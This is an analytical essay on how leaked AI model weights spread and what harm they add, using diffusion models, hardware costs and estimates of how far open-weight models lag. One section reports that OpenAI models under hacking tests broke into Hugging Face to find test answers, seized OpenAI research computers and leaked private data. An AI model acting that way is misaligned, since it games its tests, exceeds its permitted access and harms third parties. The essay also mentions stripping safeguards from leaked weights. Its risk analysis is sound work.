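David Lindner, head of information security at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the breach "was bound to happen", because thousands of people at the 40 companies probably had access. That is plausible for the same reason as the calculation above. He also thought that if a random chat group had got in, China already had, but this is a guess. He offered no evidence of Chinese access, and the group had a contractor among its members, an advantage that a foreign government may not have had.

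An access breach costs more the longer it lasts. In a practice known as LLMjacking, criminals hijack companies' accounts with AI providers and resell access to the models. Fireworks linked its own breaches to this practice. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) cites Google investigators who had seen fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day, and totals of up to $1 million at some organisations before they cut the criminals off. At $100,000 a day, a victim who notices on the first day saves $900,000 compared with one who notices on the tenth. A company whose weights are shared by torrent would not make a similar saving by noticing on the first day instead of the tenth, because strangers had LLaMA running within a day.

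#### The Hugging Face incident, July 2026

OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability when they broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the tests. It had switched off some of the usual safeguards to see what the models could do. A research model that the company never meant to release was mainly responsible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the dates.

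| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | A model in training reaches the internet without permission |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after an internal system fails |
| 8 July | OpenAI finishes rebuilding the system, and models get back onto the internet |
| 10–12 July | Models break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing who is behind it |
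| 19 July | An alarm at OpenAI goes off, and staff start to stop the tests |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

An OpenAI team had noticed the unauthorised internet access in late May, but the people who handled the incident in July did not grasp what it meant. They repaired the system, and OpenAI restarted its tests while the models still had the tendencies that had caused the trouble. This is the AI case closest to Denver's early reopening, because in both places an apparent improvement hid the fact that the cause was still present.

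The length of the lapse mattered here as well. If OpenAI had stopped the tests on 9 July, the break-in at Hugging Face would not have happened. In the week after the break-in, the models also gained full control of a group of OpenAI's own research computers. OpenAI later estimated that a monitoring system it already used on other work would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face.

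In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials. It found no evidence that anyone had tampered with the public models it hosts, which many other companies download and use. It revoked the credentials and rebuilt the affected machines.

OpenAI stopped the tests and delayed some of its most advanced training. OpenAI (2026) stated in an update on 28 July that it had also deactivated and encrypted the research model and closed it to its researchers. This worked because OpenAI apparently held every copy, and it reported no sign that a model had sent its own weights elsewhere. If a model had done so, locking up the original would have achieved as little as Meta's takedown requests did.

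OpenAI could stop the incident, but it could not undo a small leak of files that happened during it. Some of the models copied private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset, where other people could have downloaded it before anyone took it down.

### How far the record can be trusted

All three known leaks of weights spread widely, but they don't show that leaks usually do, because they are known only through the files appearing in public. If a thief took a model and kept it on one computer, the theft would become known only if the victim found the break-in and announced it. The sample therefore leaves out most of the leaks that did not spread. Genetic tests revealed small introductions of COVID-19 in New Zealand, but there is no equivalent test for copied files.

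The record may also leave out serious thefts. A government that stole a frontier model would have good reasons to keep the theft secret, and a developer that discovered it might prefer not to disclose it. Bengio and colleagues warn that data centres may not withstand the best-resourced attackers. Suppose, purely for illustration, that only one theft in ten becomes public. The chance that three thefts would all stay secret is then 73% (0.9³). Unless most thefts become public, the lack of confirmed cases up to December 2025 is only mild evidence that there were none.

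The leaked models were also weak by today's standards. LLaMA needed further training before it followed instructions reliably, and in 2024 people could already download a model close to the Mistral one. In July 2026, by contrast, open-weight models did not yet have the hacking abilities of Mythos or of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the OpenAI models in the Hugging Face incident, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026). It cited estimates that GLM 5.2, a leading open-weight model, was about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. But Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol were such a large advance that Epoch AI could not tell how long open models would take to match them.

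A leak of either model that month would have given people an ability they could not get from a public download. LLaMA's apparently harmless history is a poor guide to how they would have used that ability. It is more useful for judging whether the files would have been recovered, because torrents and takedown requests work the same way regardless of the model's capability. But fewer people would be able to run a much larger model, which could slow its spread.

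## How copied weights spread, and where infection is a poor model

All three known leaks of weights began with someone who wanted strangers to have the files. But premises 3 and 4 also have to cover other leaks, such as a theft by someone who keeps the files private or a mistake that the developer corrects within an hour. Nobody has data on how such leaks spread, so we have to reason from how copying works. A model from marketing research of how new products spread fits copied files better than the epidemic model does. It supports premise 4, but only once people are sharing the files.

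### Copying compared with infection

| Feature | Influenza | Copied weights |
|---|---|---|
| What passes on | A virus that can change as it spreads | An exact copy, as capable as the original |
| Recovery | Usually within days or weeks | None, since holders keep the file until they delete it |
| Immunity | Builds up and shields other people | None, and every holder is a possible source |
| Route | From person to person | One public host can supply everyone |
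| Choice | People infect others without meaning to | Holders decide whether to share |
| What the recipient needs | Susceptibility to the virus | Computing power and skill to run the model |
| Deliberate changes | None | Holders can remove safeguards or make the model easier to run |

The lack of immunity has the largest effect on the final outcome. In the simple epidemic model with an R0 of 2, other people's immunity spares about 20% of the population. The spread of a file also slows as fewer people are left who want it and don't have it. But people who have the file do nothing to protect the rest, and any of them could supply another copy. A leaked file therefore has no herd immunity threshold and no overshoot.

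A public hosting site also removes the stage at which many infections die out, because people can get the file without knowing anyone who has it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 3 million downloads a month for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The number of downloads is not the number of people, since automated systems often fetch the same file repeatedly. OpenAI could reverse an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter users excessively because that model runs on its own servers, but it could not recall downloaded copies of gpt-oss-120b.

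Holders can also change what they pass on. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) describes how people retrain an open-weight model, merge it with others or compress it, then upload the result for others to change again. It cites an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from a Llama 2 model with 70 billion weights for less than $200. The same job would probably cost much more on the largest open models now, which have about 40 times as many weights, but only one person has to pay for it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that a single modified version can reach many users. Improvements in safety spread less reliably, because each holder has to choose to install them.

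These differences make a leaked file harder to contain than influenza. Containment is easier, however, because holders can keep their copies private and need expensive hardware to run the model. People can copy leaked weights onward, as premise 3 states, but premise 4 holds only if someone does so.

### The Bass model

In 1969 Frank Bass published an equation for how a new product spreads through a market. For leaked weights, let N be the number of people who want the file and could obtain it, and A the number who have it. Then

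dA/dt = (p + qA/N)(N − A)

The last factor, N − A, is the number of people who still lack the file. Each of them gets it from a public source at rate p, and from another holder at rate qA/N, which rises as more people get copies. When almost nobody has the file, each holder passes on about q copies a day. Nothing in the equation reduces A, because nobody recovers from having a file. As long as p is positive, or q is positive and at least one person has a copy, A keeps rising toward N.

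Suppose that there is no public source, so p is 0, and that 100,000 people want the file. Each holder passes on about one copy a day at first, so q is 1. The equation becomes

dA/dt = qA(1 − A/N)

and the ratio of people who have the file to people who lack it grows exponentially:

A/(N − A) = A₀/(N − A₀) × exp(qt)

where A₀ is the number of copies at the start. Half of the people have the file when this ratio is 1. With one initial copy the ratio starts at 1/99,999, so it takes ln(99,999), or about 11.5 days, to get there. With ten initial copies it takes ln(9,999), or about 9.2 days, and with a hundred it takes 6.9. A leak that is ten times as large therefore gains only 2.3 days, and all three leaks end with 100,000 holders.

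So the size of a leak matters little once sharing starts, which is the strongest argument for premise 4. The time to reach half of the people who want the file hardly depends on how many there are, since a million of them would add only another 2.3 days. It depends much more on q. If each holder passes on a copy every ten days instead of every day, one initial copy takes about 115 days to reach half of them and ten copies take about 92. The larger leak then spreads that far 23 days sooner, which could matter if defenders are using the time to repair software.

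Chance matters less for leaked weights than for an infection, where many single introductions die out. If holders never lose the file or stop sharing it, a chain of copies cannot die out, and bad luck only delays its growth. If q is 1 and holders share at random moments, about one leak in twenty would run three or more days behind the average case.

#### A short exposure on a public site

The effect of onward sharing is easiest to see when a file is public for a limited time. Suppose that 100,000 people want the file, and that those who don't yet have it download it at a rate of 10% a day while it is public. The table compares the results with no onward sharing and with holders sharing at a q of 1.

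| Time the file is public | Holders in the end, without sharing | Holders in the end, with sharing | Time until half have it, with sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 400 | 100,000 | 5.5 days |
| 1 day | 9,500 | 100,000 | 2.7 days |
| 1 week | 50,000 | 100,000 | 2.3 days |
| 30 days | 95,000 | 100,000 | 2.3 days |

Without sharing, a day of exposure gives the file to more than 20 times as many people as an hour does. With sharing, an hour-long leak reaches just as many people as a day-long one, about three days later. Premise 4 therefore does not follow from files being easy to copy. It holds only if q is high enough for the file to spread while people still want it.

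A torrent like the one that spread LLaMA comes close to the bottom row even if the person who posted it soon disappears, because downloaders share the file automatically. But nobody seems to have estimated p or q for LLaMA or any other leak of weights, so the values here are only illustrations.

### When holders stop sharing

In the Bass equation, every holder goes on sharing forever. In practice, people close the torrent program, lose interest or run out of disk space. They still have the file but no longer share it, so they correspond to the recovered people in an epidemic model.

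*Bass-SIR model for diffusion of new products* (2016) adds this possibility to the Bass model by letting people who have adopted a product stop influencing others. It also explains why the ordinary SIR model suits new products poorly. In the SIR model, all infections from outside the population are present at the start, but people keep hearing about a new product from advertising long after its launch. Leaked weights can fit either description, depending on whether there is still a public source.

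While a public source remains, people who stop sharing only slow the spread. According to *Diffusion of new products with recovering consumers* (2017), the SIR model has a threshold for whether a disease becomes an epidemic or dies out, whereas the question in the Bass-SIR model is how fast adoption happens. The pattern of contacts also matters less than in an epidemic. A few links between otherwise distant groups can make a large difference to the spread of a disease in the SIR model, but the 2016 work found that they have a negligible effect for products.

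Without a public source, p is 0 and the threshold applies again. If each holder passes on one copy a day but shares for only half a day on average, each copy produces half a new copy on average. One leaked copy then becomes about two in total, and ten become about 20, so the final number of copies is proportional to the size of the leak. If holders share for two days on average, each copy produces two more at first. About half of single-copy leaks then die out, as would happen with single introductions of an infection with an R0 of 2, and the rest reach about 80% of the people who want the file.

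The two results differ only in how long people keep sharing, so they don't contradict each other. The epidemic model is therefore a better guide to a leak that passes privately between acquaintances than to one on a public site. Even for private leaks, the model has a weakness, because someone who has stopped sharing a file can start again at will, even years later, whereas a recovered influenza patient can't choose to become infectious again.

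### Copies that stay secret

A state or company that steals a frontier model has good reasons not to share it, because the model is worth more to the thief while rivals lack it and every extra copy makes discovery more likely. In that case p and q are both close to zero, and the number of holders stays at one. If two more thieves get in during the same lapse, there are three holders and perhaps three times as much harm. The size of the leak matters here for the same reason as in the no-sharing column above.

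A criminal group is harder to predict. It could sell copies, but each buyer could then undercut it by reselling the model. It might earn more by keeping the file and selling access, as criminals already do with hijacked accounts. In that case the model gains users while the number of copies stays low.

Stolen copies may not stay secret, either. Suppose three groups each hold a copy, and each has an independent 10% chance per year of losing control of it through a theft or a disgruntled employee. The chance that at least one copy gets out within two years is 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%. Even if the original lapse lasted only an hour, the risk continues for as long as anyone keeps the file. A copy that gets out two years later will probably do less harm, since openly available models may have caught up by then, as "How much harm an early leak adds" discusses.

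### Before the first copy is out

A virus can enter a city in a moment, but a large file takes time to transfer. At one gigabit a second, a terabyte (8 trillion bits) takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released the weights of its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, and they take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). The table compares them with those of the smallest LLaMA model of 2023.

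| File | At 100 megabits a second | At 1 gigabit a second | At 10 gigabits a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest LLaMA model, 14 gigabytes | 19 minutes | 2 minutes | 11 seconds |
| One terabyte | 22 hours | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes |
| Kimi K3, 1.56 terabytes | 35 hours | 3.5 hours | 21 minutes |

If a lapse is shorter than the transfer time, no complete copy gets out. In the earlier example, an hour on a public site produced 400 holders. With a file the size of Kimi K3 (1.56 terabytes), only people with a connection faster than about 3.5 gigabits a second could have finished within the hour. A developer could also lengthen the transfer by limiting outgoing traffic from the machines that hold the weights. At 10 megabits a second, a thief would need about two weeks to copy the same file.

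Transfer time protects the weights less than the table suggests. Kimi K3 comes as 96 separate files, and a thief who gets half of them today may get the rest during another lapse next month. Two people with different halves can combine them. A thief can also compress the weights before moving them, and the copy of Mistral's model that leaked in 2024 was compressed. An employee can carry the weights out of the building on a disk without using the network.

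File size also limits q. A home connection that uploads at 100 megabits a second can send at most 0.7 copies of Kimi K3 a day, so a q of 1 would be too high if everyone shared over connections like that. At a q of 0.7, one initial copy takes about 17 days to reach half of 100,000 people, compared with 11.5 days at a q of 1. A holder with a gigabit connection could send nearly seven copies a day, so upload speed alone does not keep q low.

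#### The chance of a first copy

Even a lapse that lasts long enough may pass without anyone noticing it. Let h be the rate at which a shared copy gets out while the lapse lasts. If the rate is constant, a lapse of length t has a probability of

1 − exp(−ht)

of producing at least one shared copy. When ht is small, this is almost equal to ht, so a lapse that lasts twice as long is nearly twice as likely to lead to a leak.

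If h is 5% a day, the probability that a lapse leads to a shared copy is 0.2% for a lapse of an hour, 5% for a day, 30% for a week and 78% for a month. Closing the lapse after a day instead of a week avoids about five sixths of the risk. The transfer time can be included by subtracting it from t, with a probability of zero for any lapse shorter than the transfer time.

This is the main reason premise 4 is wrong as a general statement. If a shared copy gets out, the weights spread as far after a short lapse as after a long one, but a short lapse is much less likely to let one out. The expected number of holders is the probability that a shared copy gets out multiplied by the number of holders it would lead to. Even if that second number is always the same, the expected number rises almost in proportion to the length of the lapse when lapses are short.

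The length of a lapse matters less for model weights than it did for a city that dropped its influenza measures. In the simple example of a pause in control, a two-week pause added more than 250 times as many infections as a one-day pause. If the chance that exposure leads to a shared copy, h, is 5% a day, two weeks of exposure are only about ten times as likely to lead to one as a single day. The probability levels off with longer exposure because a first copy can get out only once.

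Nobody has measured h, and it must vary widely. If a company accidentally posts its weights on a popular site, someone may start to download them within minutes, and h could be one per hour or more. In that case, a day-long lapse is about as bad as a month-long one. If the lapse is a weak password on an internal system, h may be tiny until an attacker discovers the weakness and high afterwards. The formula, however, treats every day of a lapse as equally dangerous. This is reasonable if outsiders are scanning for mistakes at random, but less so if one determined group needs several weeks to break in.

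### Who could run a leaked model

A person with influenza can infect others without any equipment, whereas a copy of the weights is useless to someone who cannot run it. The hardware needed depends on the model's size, which developers of closed models rarely publish, so the best guide is a large open-weight model with similar abilities. Moonshot's Kimi K3 is one such model. According to Hugging Face's *Kimi K3*, it scored 88.3 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, against 88.0 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 88.8 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It was further behind on some other tests. The comparison comes from Moonshot, and the closed models may well be larger or smaller than Kimi K3.

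Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, most of them stored in 4 bits each. The cloud company Hyperstack calculates that they take up about 1.4 terabytes before any overhead. The model uses only 104 billion weights for each token, a piece of text somewhat shorter than a word. This reduces the computation, but which weights it uses changes from token to token, so it needs quick access to all of them. In practice, that means keeping them in the memory of many GPUs, the chips that usually run AI models.

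A machine with eight Nvidia B200 chips has 1,536 gigabytes of memory, slightly too little to hold the weights alone, according to Umans' *Kimi K3 from day zero*. The following arrangements work, at least for light use.

| Chips | Total memory | Reported price or speed |
|---|---|---|
| 8 B300 | 2,304 gigabytes | $53.92 an hour |
| 16 H200 | 2,256 gigabytes | 17 tokens a second for one request, 147 in total for 54 requests |
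| 32 H100 | 2,560 gigabytes | $70.40 an hour |

The prices are what the cloud company Spheron (2026) charged on 12 November for spare capacity, which a provider can usually take back at short notice. The speeds come from a user's report on Hugging Face. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a post by the makers of vLLM, free software for running large models, warns that the model can "barely fit" on a machine with eight B300 chips. Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips to serve many customers efficiently, according to Hyperstack.

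At Spheron's price, eight B300 chips cost about $1,300 a day or $39,000 a month. Tse and colleagues argue that the risk from the largest open models is concentrated among well-resourced actors because using these models takes computing power and expertise. That is true of large-scale use and of retraining, which usually needs more memory than running the model. But a small company or a criminal gang could afford to run a copy for a few days, so "well-resourced" has to include them too.

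LLaMA spread to laptops after a programmer reduced each weight from 16 bits to 4. The same step would help less with a model like Kimi K3, which is already at 4 bits. Even at 2 bits it would take up about 700 gigabytes. A patient owner could leave the weights on a disk and read them as needed. Each token uses about 52 gigabytes of weights, so a fast consumer drive that reads 7 gigabytes a second would take around seven seconds per token, and a reply of 500 tokens would take about an hour. (Keeping the most frequently used weights in memory would speed this up somewhat.)

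The hardware requirement may also change. Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.6 runs on one machine with eight H200 chips, according to deployment instructions on Hugging Face, while Kimi K3 needs two such machines. In November 2026 Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is the same size as K3. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that Huawei had announced support for the new model on Huawei systems, so someone with a copy of the weights might not need American chips.

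#### Skill and software

The user who ran Kimi K3 on 16 H200 chips first tried vLLM, but a memory fault made it unusable on those chips. Another free program worked after two adjustments, and the model then took 13 minutes to start. Someone with experience of large computer systems could do this, but most people who can download a file could not.

A leaked model would probably be harder to set up than an openly released one, at least at first. The vLLM team had software ready for Kimi K3 on the day of release because it had started work before Moonshot published the weights, whereas nobody prepares public software for a leak. If a closed model has an unusual design, whoever holds the weights needs the developer's code or has to work out from the weights how the parts fit together. But a thief who can reach the weights may also be able to take the code, and once one holder has written working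 software, others can copy it.

Zhang distinguishes people who might misuse a model by six attributes: money, equipment, technical skill, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity and available time. Someone may be able to run a leaked model but lack the knowledge to do serious harm with it, or have the knowledge but lack the chips. So the number of people with a copy can be far larger than the number who could use it dangerously.

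This limits how far a working model can spread, but it does not necessarily slow the spread. Suppose only 1,000 of the 100,000 people can run the model, and the others don't download 1.5 terabytes they cannot use. With N at 1,000 and q still at 1, one initial copy reaches half of them in about 6.9 days. The spread would be slower only if holders had more trouble finding each other, which would reduce q.

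#### Users without a copy

People can use a model without having its weights if someone else runs it for them. Willison reports that on the day Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights, seven companies were already offering the model through OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models. Most of them charged $15 per million output tokens. Umans, a hosting company, also served the model from the first day, without a special agreement with Moonshot.

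Renting eight B300 chips for a day costs $1,300, which at that price would buy about 86 million tokens of output from a host. Anyone who needs fewer tokens a day is better off paying a host, and hardly any individual needs that many. So after an open release, a few companies with copies can serve nearly everyone.

A leaked model would probably be harder for people to use in this way than an openly released one. Established companies would risk legal action if they sold access to stolen weights, and their customers might not trust them with confidential data. A host that operates illegally would have fewer chips and would need to find customers discreetly. But even one such host could let thousands of people use the model without having its weights.

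Computing power limits these hosts too. Moonshot could make as many copies of Kimi K3 as it wanted, but it stopped taking new subscribers three days after unveiling the model because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity, according to Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. The number of copies is a poor measure of how much people can use a leaked model. A government with 8,000 B300 chips counts as one holder in the Bass equation, even though it could run 1,000 copies of a model the size of Kimi K3 at once, as many as 1,000 separate groups with eight chips each.

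## How much harm an early leak adds

The harm that a leak adds depends on how long its holders have an ability that other people cannot download, and on what they do with it in that time. Developers keep publishing better open-weight models, and once one of these can do everything the leaked model can, criminals no longer need the leaked copy. This counts against premise 5, that spread determines harm. A leak that reached 100,000 people would not always do far more damage than one that reached three.

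### The added-harm calculation

In its simplest form,

added harm = capable misusers × harm each one does per month × months of lead time left

A capable misuser is a person or group that can get a copy of the model, has the hardware and skill to use it, and wants to do damage. Suppose that 50 capable misusers each do $1 million of damage a month, and that the model leaks on the day its developer finishes it. These rates are invented, because nobody has measured them for any leak. Over the next three years, the misusers do $1.8 billion of damage, whatever the lead time. The last column shows how much of this damage would not have happened without the leak.

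| Lead time | Added harm | Share of three years' harm |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $150 million | 8% |
| 12 months | $600 million | 33% |
| 24 months | $1.2 billion | 67% |

The leak's share ranges from a twelfth to two thirds, depending only on when open-weight developers catch up. The number of misusers is the same in every row.

The age of the leaked model matters for the same reason. Mistral's model was about four months old when it leaked. If open-weight developers need six months to match a new model, a model that leaks after four months has only two months of lead left.

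The speed of copying also matters more when the lead is short. In the earlier example of private sharing, where each holder passed on a copy every ten days, the model took about 115 days to spread from one holder to half of the people who wanted it. An equally good open model would be available before then if the lead were three months, but the slow start would make little difference if the lead were two years.

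The harm a leak adds is its marginal risk, a concept Zhang credits to Kapoor and colleagues (2024). Its size depends on which existing tools the leaked model is compared with. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tested it on practical knowledge and troubleshooting in biology. According to Zhang, it scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's frontier closed model, and other leading open-weight models did about as well. If the closed model had leaked that month, its marginal risk on this test would have been close to zero compared with those open models, but perhaps considerable compared with a textbook and a search engine. OpenAI still concluded that releasing gpt-oss-120b could add new biological capabilities, so similar scores on one test do not establish that the marginal risk is negligible.

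### How far behind open-weight models are

The newest estimate is also one of the shortest. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures the lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached the best open-weight model's score on a general index. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was 93 days behind Claude Fable 5.1. The lag had been 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open-weight model. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

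Epoch AI made a similar comparison for every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, using an index that combines many benchmarks, and found an average lag of four months. To account for uncertainty in the scores, it recalculated them many times from random samples of the results. It used a lenient standard, counting an open model as having caught up if it scored higher than the closed model in at least 5% of these recalculations. The average lag is six months if the open model's best-estimate score has to be higher than the closed model's.

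Public benchmarks may overstate how capable open-weight models are, since developers can tune a model to do well on them. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by 4-6 months on the public ones, but by 8-10 months on those whose questions are secret. In the spring of 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, about eight months behind. According to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, the model did worse in private tests than DeepSeek's own report suggested.

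A general score can also hide a larger gap in a dangerous ability. When Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 in July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the supposed American lead of six to twelve months might have collapsed. A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that the model was behind the leading models at hacking. In 41 tasks attacking a web browser's software, Kimi K3 never ran code of its choice on the target, which is the most serious kind of break-in. The best closed models did so in an average of 20 tasks. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, while the best American models completed 28.5.

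Three other estimates cover hacking specifically. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June 2026. AISI reports in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that GLM-5.2 matches a four-month-old closed model on short tasks and a model nearly seven months old on long simulated attacks. AISI regards the second comparison as weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) also puts the model about four months behind on hacking, but about six months behind overall. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by Epoch AI in October, estimates a lag of six to seven months for its successor, GLM-5.3.

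| Estimate | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Best on each day | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter standard |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4-7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6-7 months |

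All of these figures give the age of the closed model that the best open one has just matched, but the harm from a leak depends on how long open developers will take to match the leaked model. The two can differ if a closed model is a large advance. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives an example from June 2026. The open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a general index, level with a closed model released 3.4 months earlier, but Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60. The 3.4-month lag did not show how long open models would take to gain the other nine points.

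Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, was such an advance in hacking. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert thinks GLM-5.3 matched it by September (*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, 2026). Barry's estimate suggests that GLM-5.3 was near Mythos's level or somewhat below it. If Lambert is right, a leak of Mythos in April would have had a lead of about five months, which is closer to the first row of the added-harm table than to the second.

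### Falling costs

The number of capable misusers is unlikely to stay at 50, because the same ability keeps getting cheaper. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), published by Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. Roodman and Bye tracked the lowest cost of reaching various scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, a score of 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates a slower fall, of 5-fold to 10-fold a year.

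The cost of a given level of performance falls fastest when that level is new. Roodman and Bye estimate that it falls 66% a quarter at first and 32% a quarter two years later. So a criminal who waits a few months after a leak may save a lot of money.

Eight chips that could run a model the size of Kimi K3 cost about $39,000 a month to rent. If the cost of the same ability fell 13-fold in a year, a group could then have it for about $3,000 a month. The group would probably do this by switching to a newer, smaller model, since the leaked one would still need as much memory. A leaked frontier model is therefore most valuable to people with money, in the first months after the leak. Poorer misusers may never use it, because a cheaper open model will arrive before they can afford to run the leaked one.

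The open models that catch up are often already cheaper. A full run of AISI's long simulated attacks cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far. Benchmark prices leave out other expenses of a crime, such as finding victims and laundering the proceeds, so a 13-fold drop in the model's price will not by itself multiply the number of criminals by 13.

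### Distillation

Open-weight developers can also catch up by distillation, which means training a model to imitate a stronger model's answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese firms of doing this with Claude. The imitating model may not be quite as good, but its developer can skip much of the work of finding out how to produce good answers. Competitors could distill any closed model that the public can use, which shortens the lead time even without a leak.

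A company can try to block customers who ask suspiciously many questions, but it has less control over conversations its ordinary customers have already had. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, describes buying these conversations from third parties as harder to stop.

Distillation can only pass on what the teacher model answers. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weakness at hacking. A plausible reason is that closed models refuse many requests to build attacks, so few examples of attacks end up in the training data. If so, open models will catch up most slowly in the abilities that closed developers guard most carefully, and a leak will add the most harm through those abilities.

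A leak would remove this obstacle. Someone who holds the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing and then ask it as many questions as their chips can handle. They can also read the probability that the model assigns to each possible next token, which is more informative for training another model than the finished text. A company with a secret stolen copy could use it to train a new model and publish that model. Thousands of people would then have some of the leaked model's abilities even though its weights had never spread.

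### Models that laboratories have not released

According to press reports in November 2026, leading laboratories hold models far stronger than the ones they offer the public. Estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones mostly leave out these unreleased models. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Epoch AI thinks its own figure may be too low, partly because leading companies do not always release their most capable models.

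For an unreleased model, two periods add up:

lead time = months until a public closed model matches it + months until an open model matches that one

If a laboratory's internal model is six months ahead of public models, and open models are three months behind the public ones, the internal model's lead time over open models is nine months. If 50 groups each did $1 million of damage a month, a leak of the internal model would add $450 million of harm, three times as much as a leak of the newest public model. A thief would presumably prefer the strongest model available, so the nine-month lead time is probably more relevant.

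The lead could be even longer if the strongest model stays inside one company, because competitors cannot distil a model they cannot query. Outside defenders also cannot use it to search their own software for flaws. AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders who have access to the best closed systems, so most defenders have not begun to prepare for a model that only its developer can use.

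However, no outsider has measured how many months of lead "far stronger" represents. Open-weight developers also hold unreleased models. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to release the weights by 27 July, but it must have had the model for some time before announcing it. The two sides' hidden leads may therefore partly cancel out.

### When a few months matter more

The calculation assumes that harm builds up at a steady rate and that the leak makes no difference once open models have caught up. In at least three situations, these assumptions make a leak look much less serious than it is.

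#### A single catastrophe

Suppose that a model without safeguards creates a 0.1% chance each month that somebody uses it to kill a million people. Twelve extra months of this risk add about 12,000 expected deaths, but there is an almost 99% chance that no such attack happens in that time. Past leaks could therefore look harmless even if the expected harm from a leak were very large, just as most quarantine failures looked harmless before Melbourne's second wave.

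A delay can prevent the catastrophe, rather than only postpone it, if the danger eventually ends. If open models create the same risk every month forever, somebody will eventually cause the catastrophe, and the delay only gives people more time to live before it. But suppose that better protection ends the danger in five years. Without a leak, open models create the risk for the last four of those years, and the chance of a catastrophe is 4.7%. A leak one year earlier extends the risk to all five years and raises the chance to 5.8%, an increase of about one percentage point. Catching the thief or fixing the leak would not reverse a catastrophe that had already happened.

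The 0.1% figure is invented, but developers take the possibility seriously. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Zhang reports that in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. These results are weak evidence that the models can give such help. But if they can, the safeguards are what prevents it, and anyone with the weights can remove those safeguards.

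#### A rival laboratory

Zhang lists the automation of AI research among the dangers that major developers plan for. A rival laboratory with a stolen model might use it to write code, run experiments and train its own next model. If this made its research 50% faster, six months with the stolen model would produce nine months of progress. The rival would keep the extra three months of progress after open models caught up, and could use its improved model to speed up the next round of research.

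This is the clearest exception to premise 5, because one secret copy could have a larger effect than 100,000 public ones, which would help the rival's competitors just as much. The size of the effect is uncertain, however. The rival already has its own models, so the stolen one helps only to the extent that it is better. If the rival was three months behind, that difference may be small. It also has to divide its chips between running the stolen model and training the new one.

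#### A leak before defences are ready

Companies with early access to Mythos fixed flaws before criminals had a similar model, so criminals could not use those flaws later. If the weights had leaked in the first week, criminals would have had the model while nearly all of those flaws were still unfixed.

Fixes also have to reach users. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 experiment with security fixes for Firefox that its developers had published but not yet sent to users. GLM-5.3 identified the flaws from the fixes and built working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. According to Lambert, one of these attacks let an attacker take files from the computer of anyone who visited a particular website. A defender's head start therefore protects users less than it seems to if it ends before they install the fixes.

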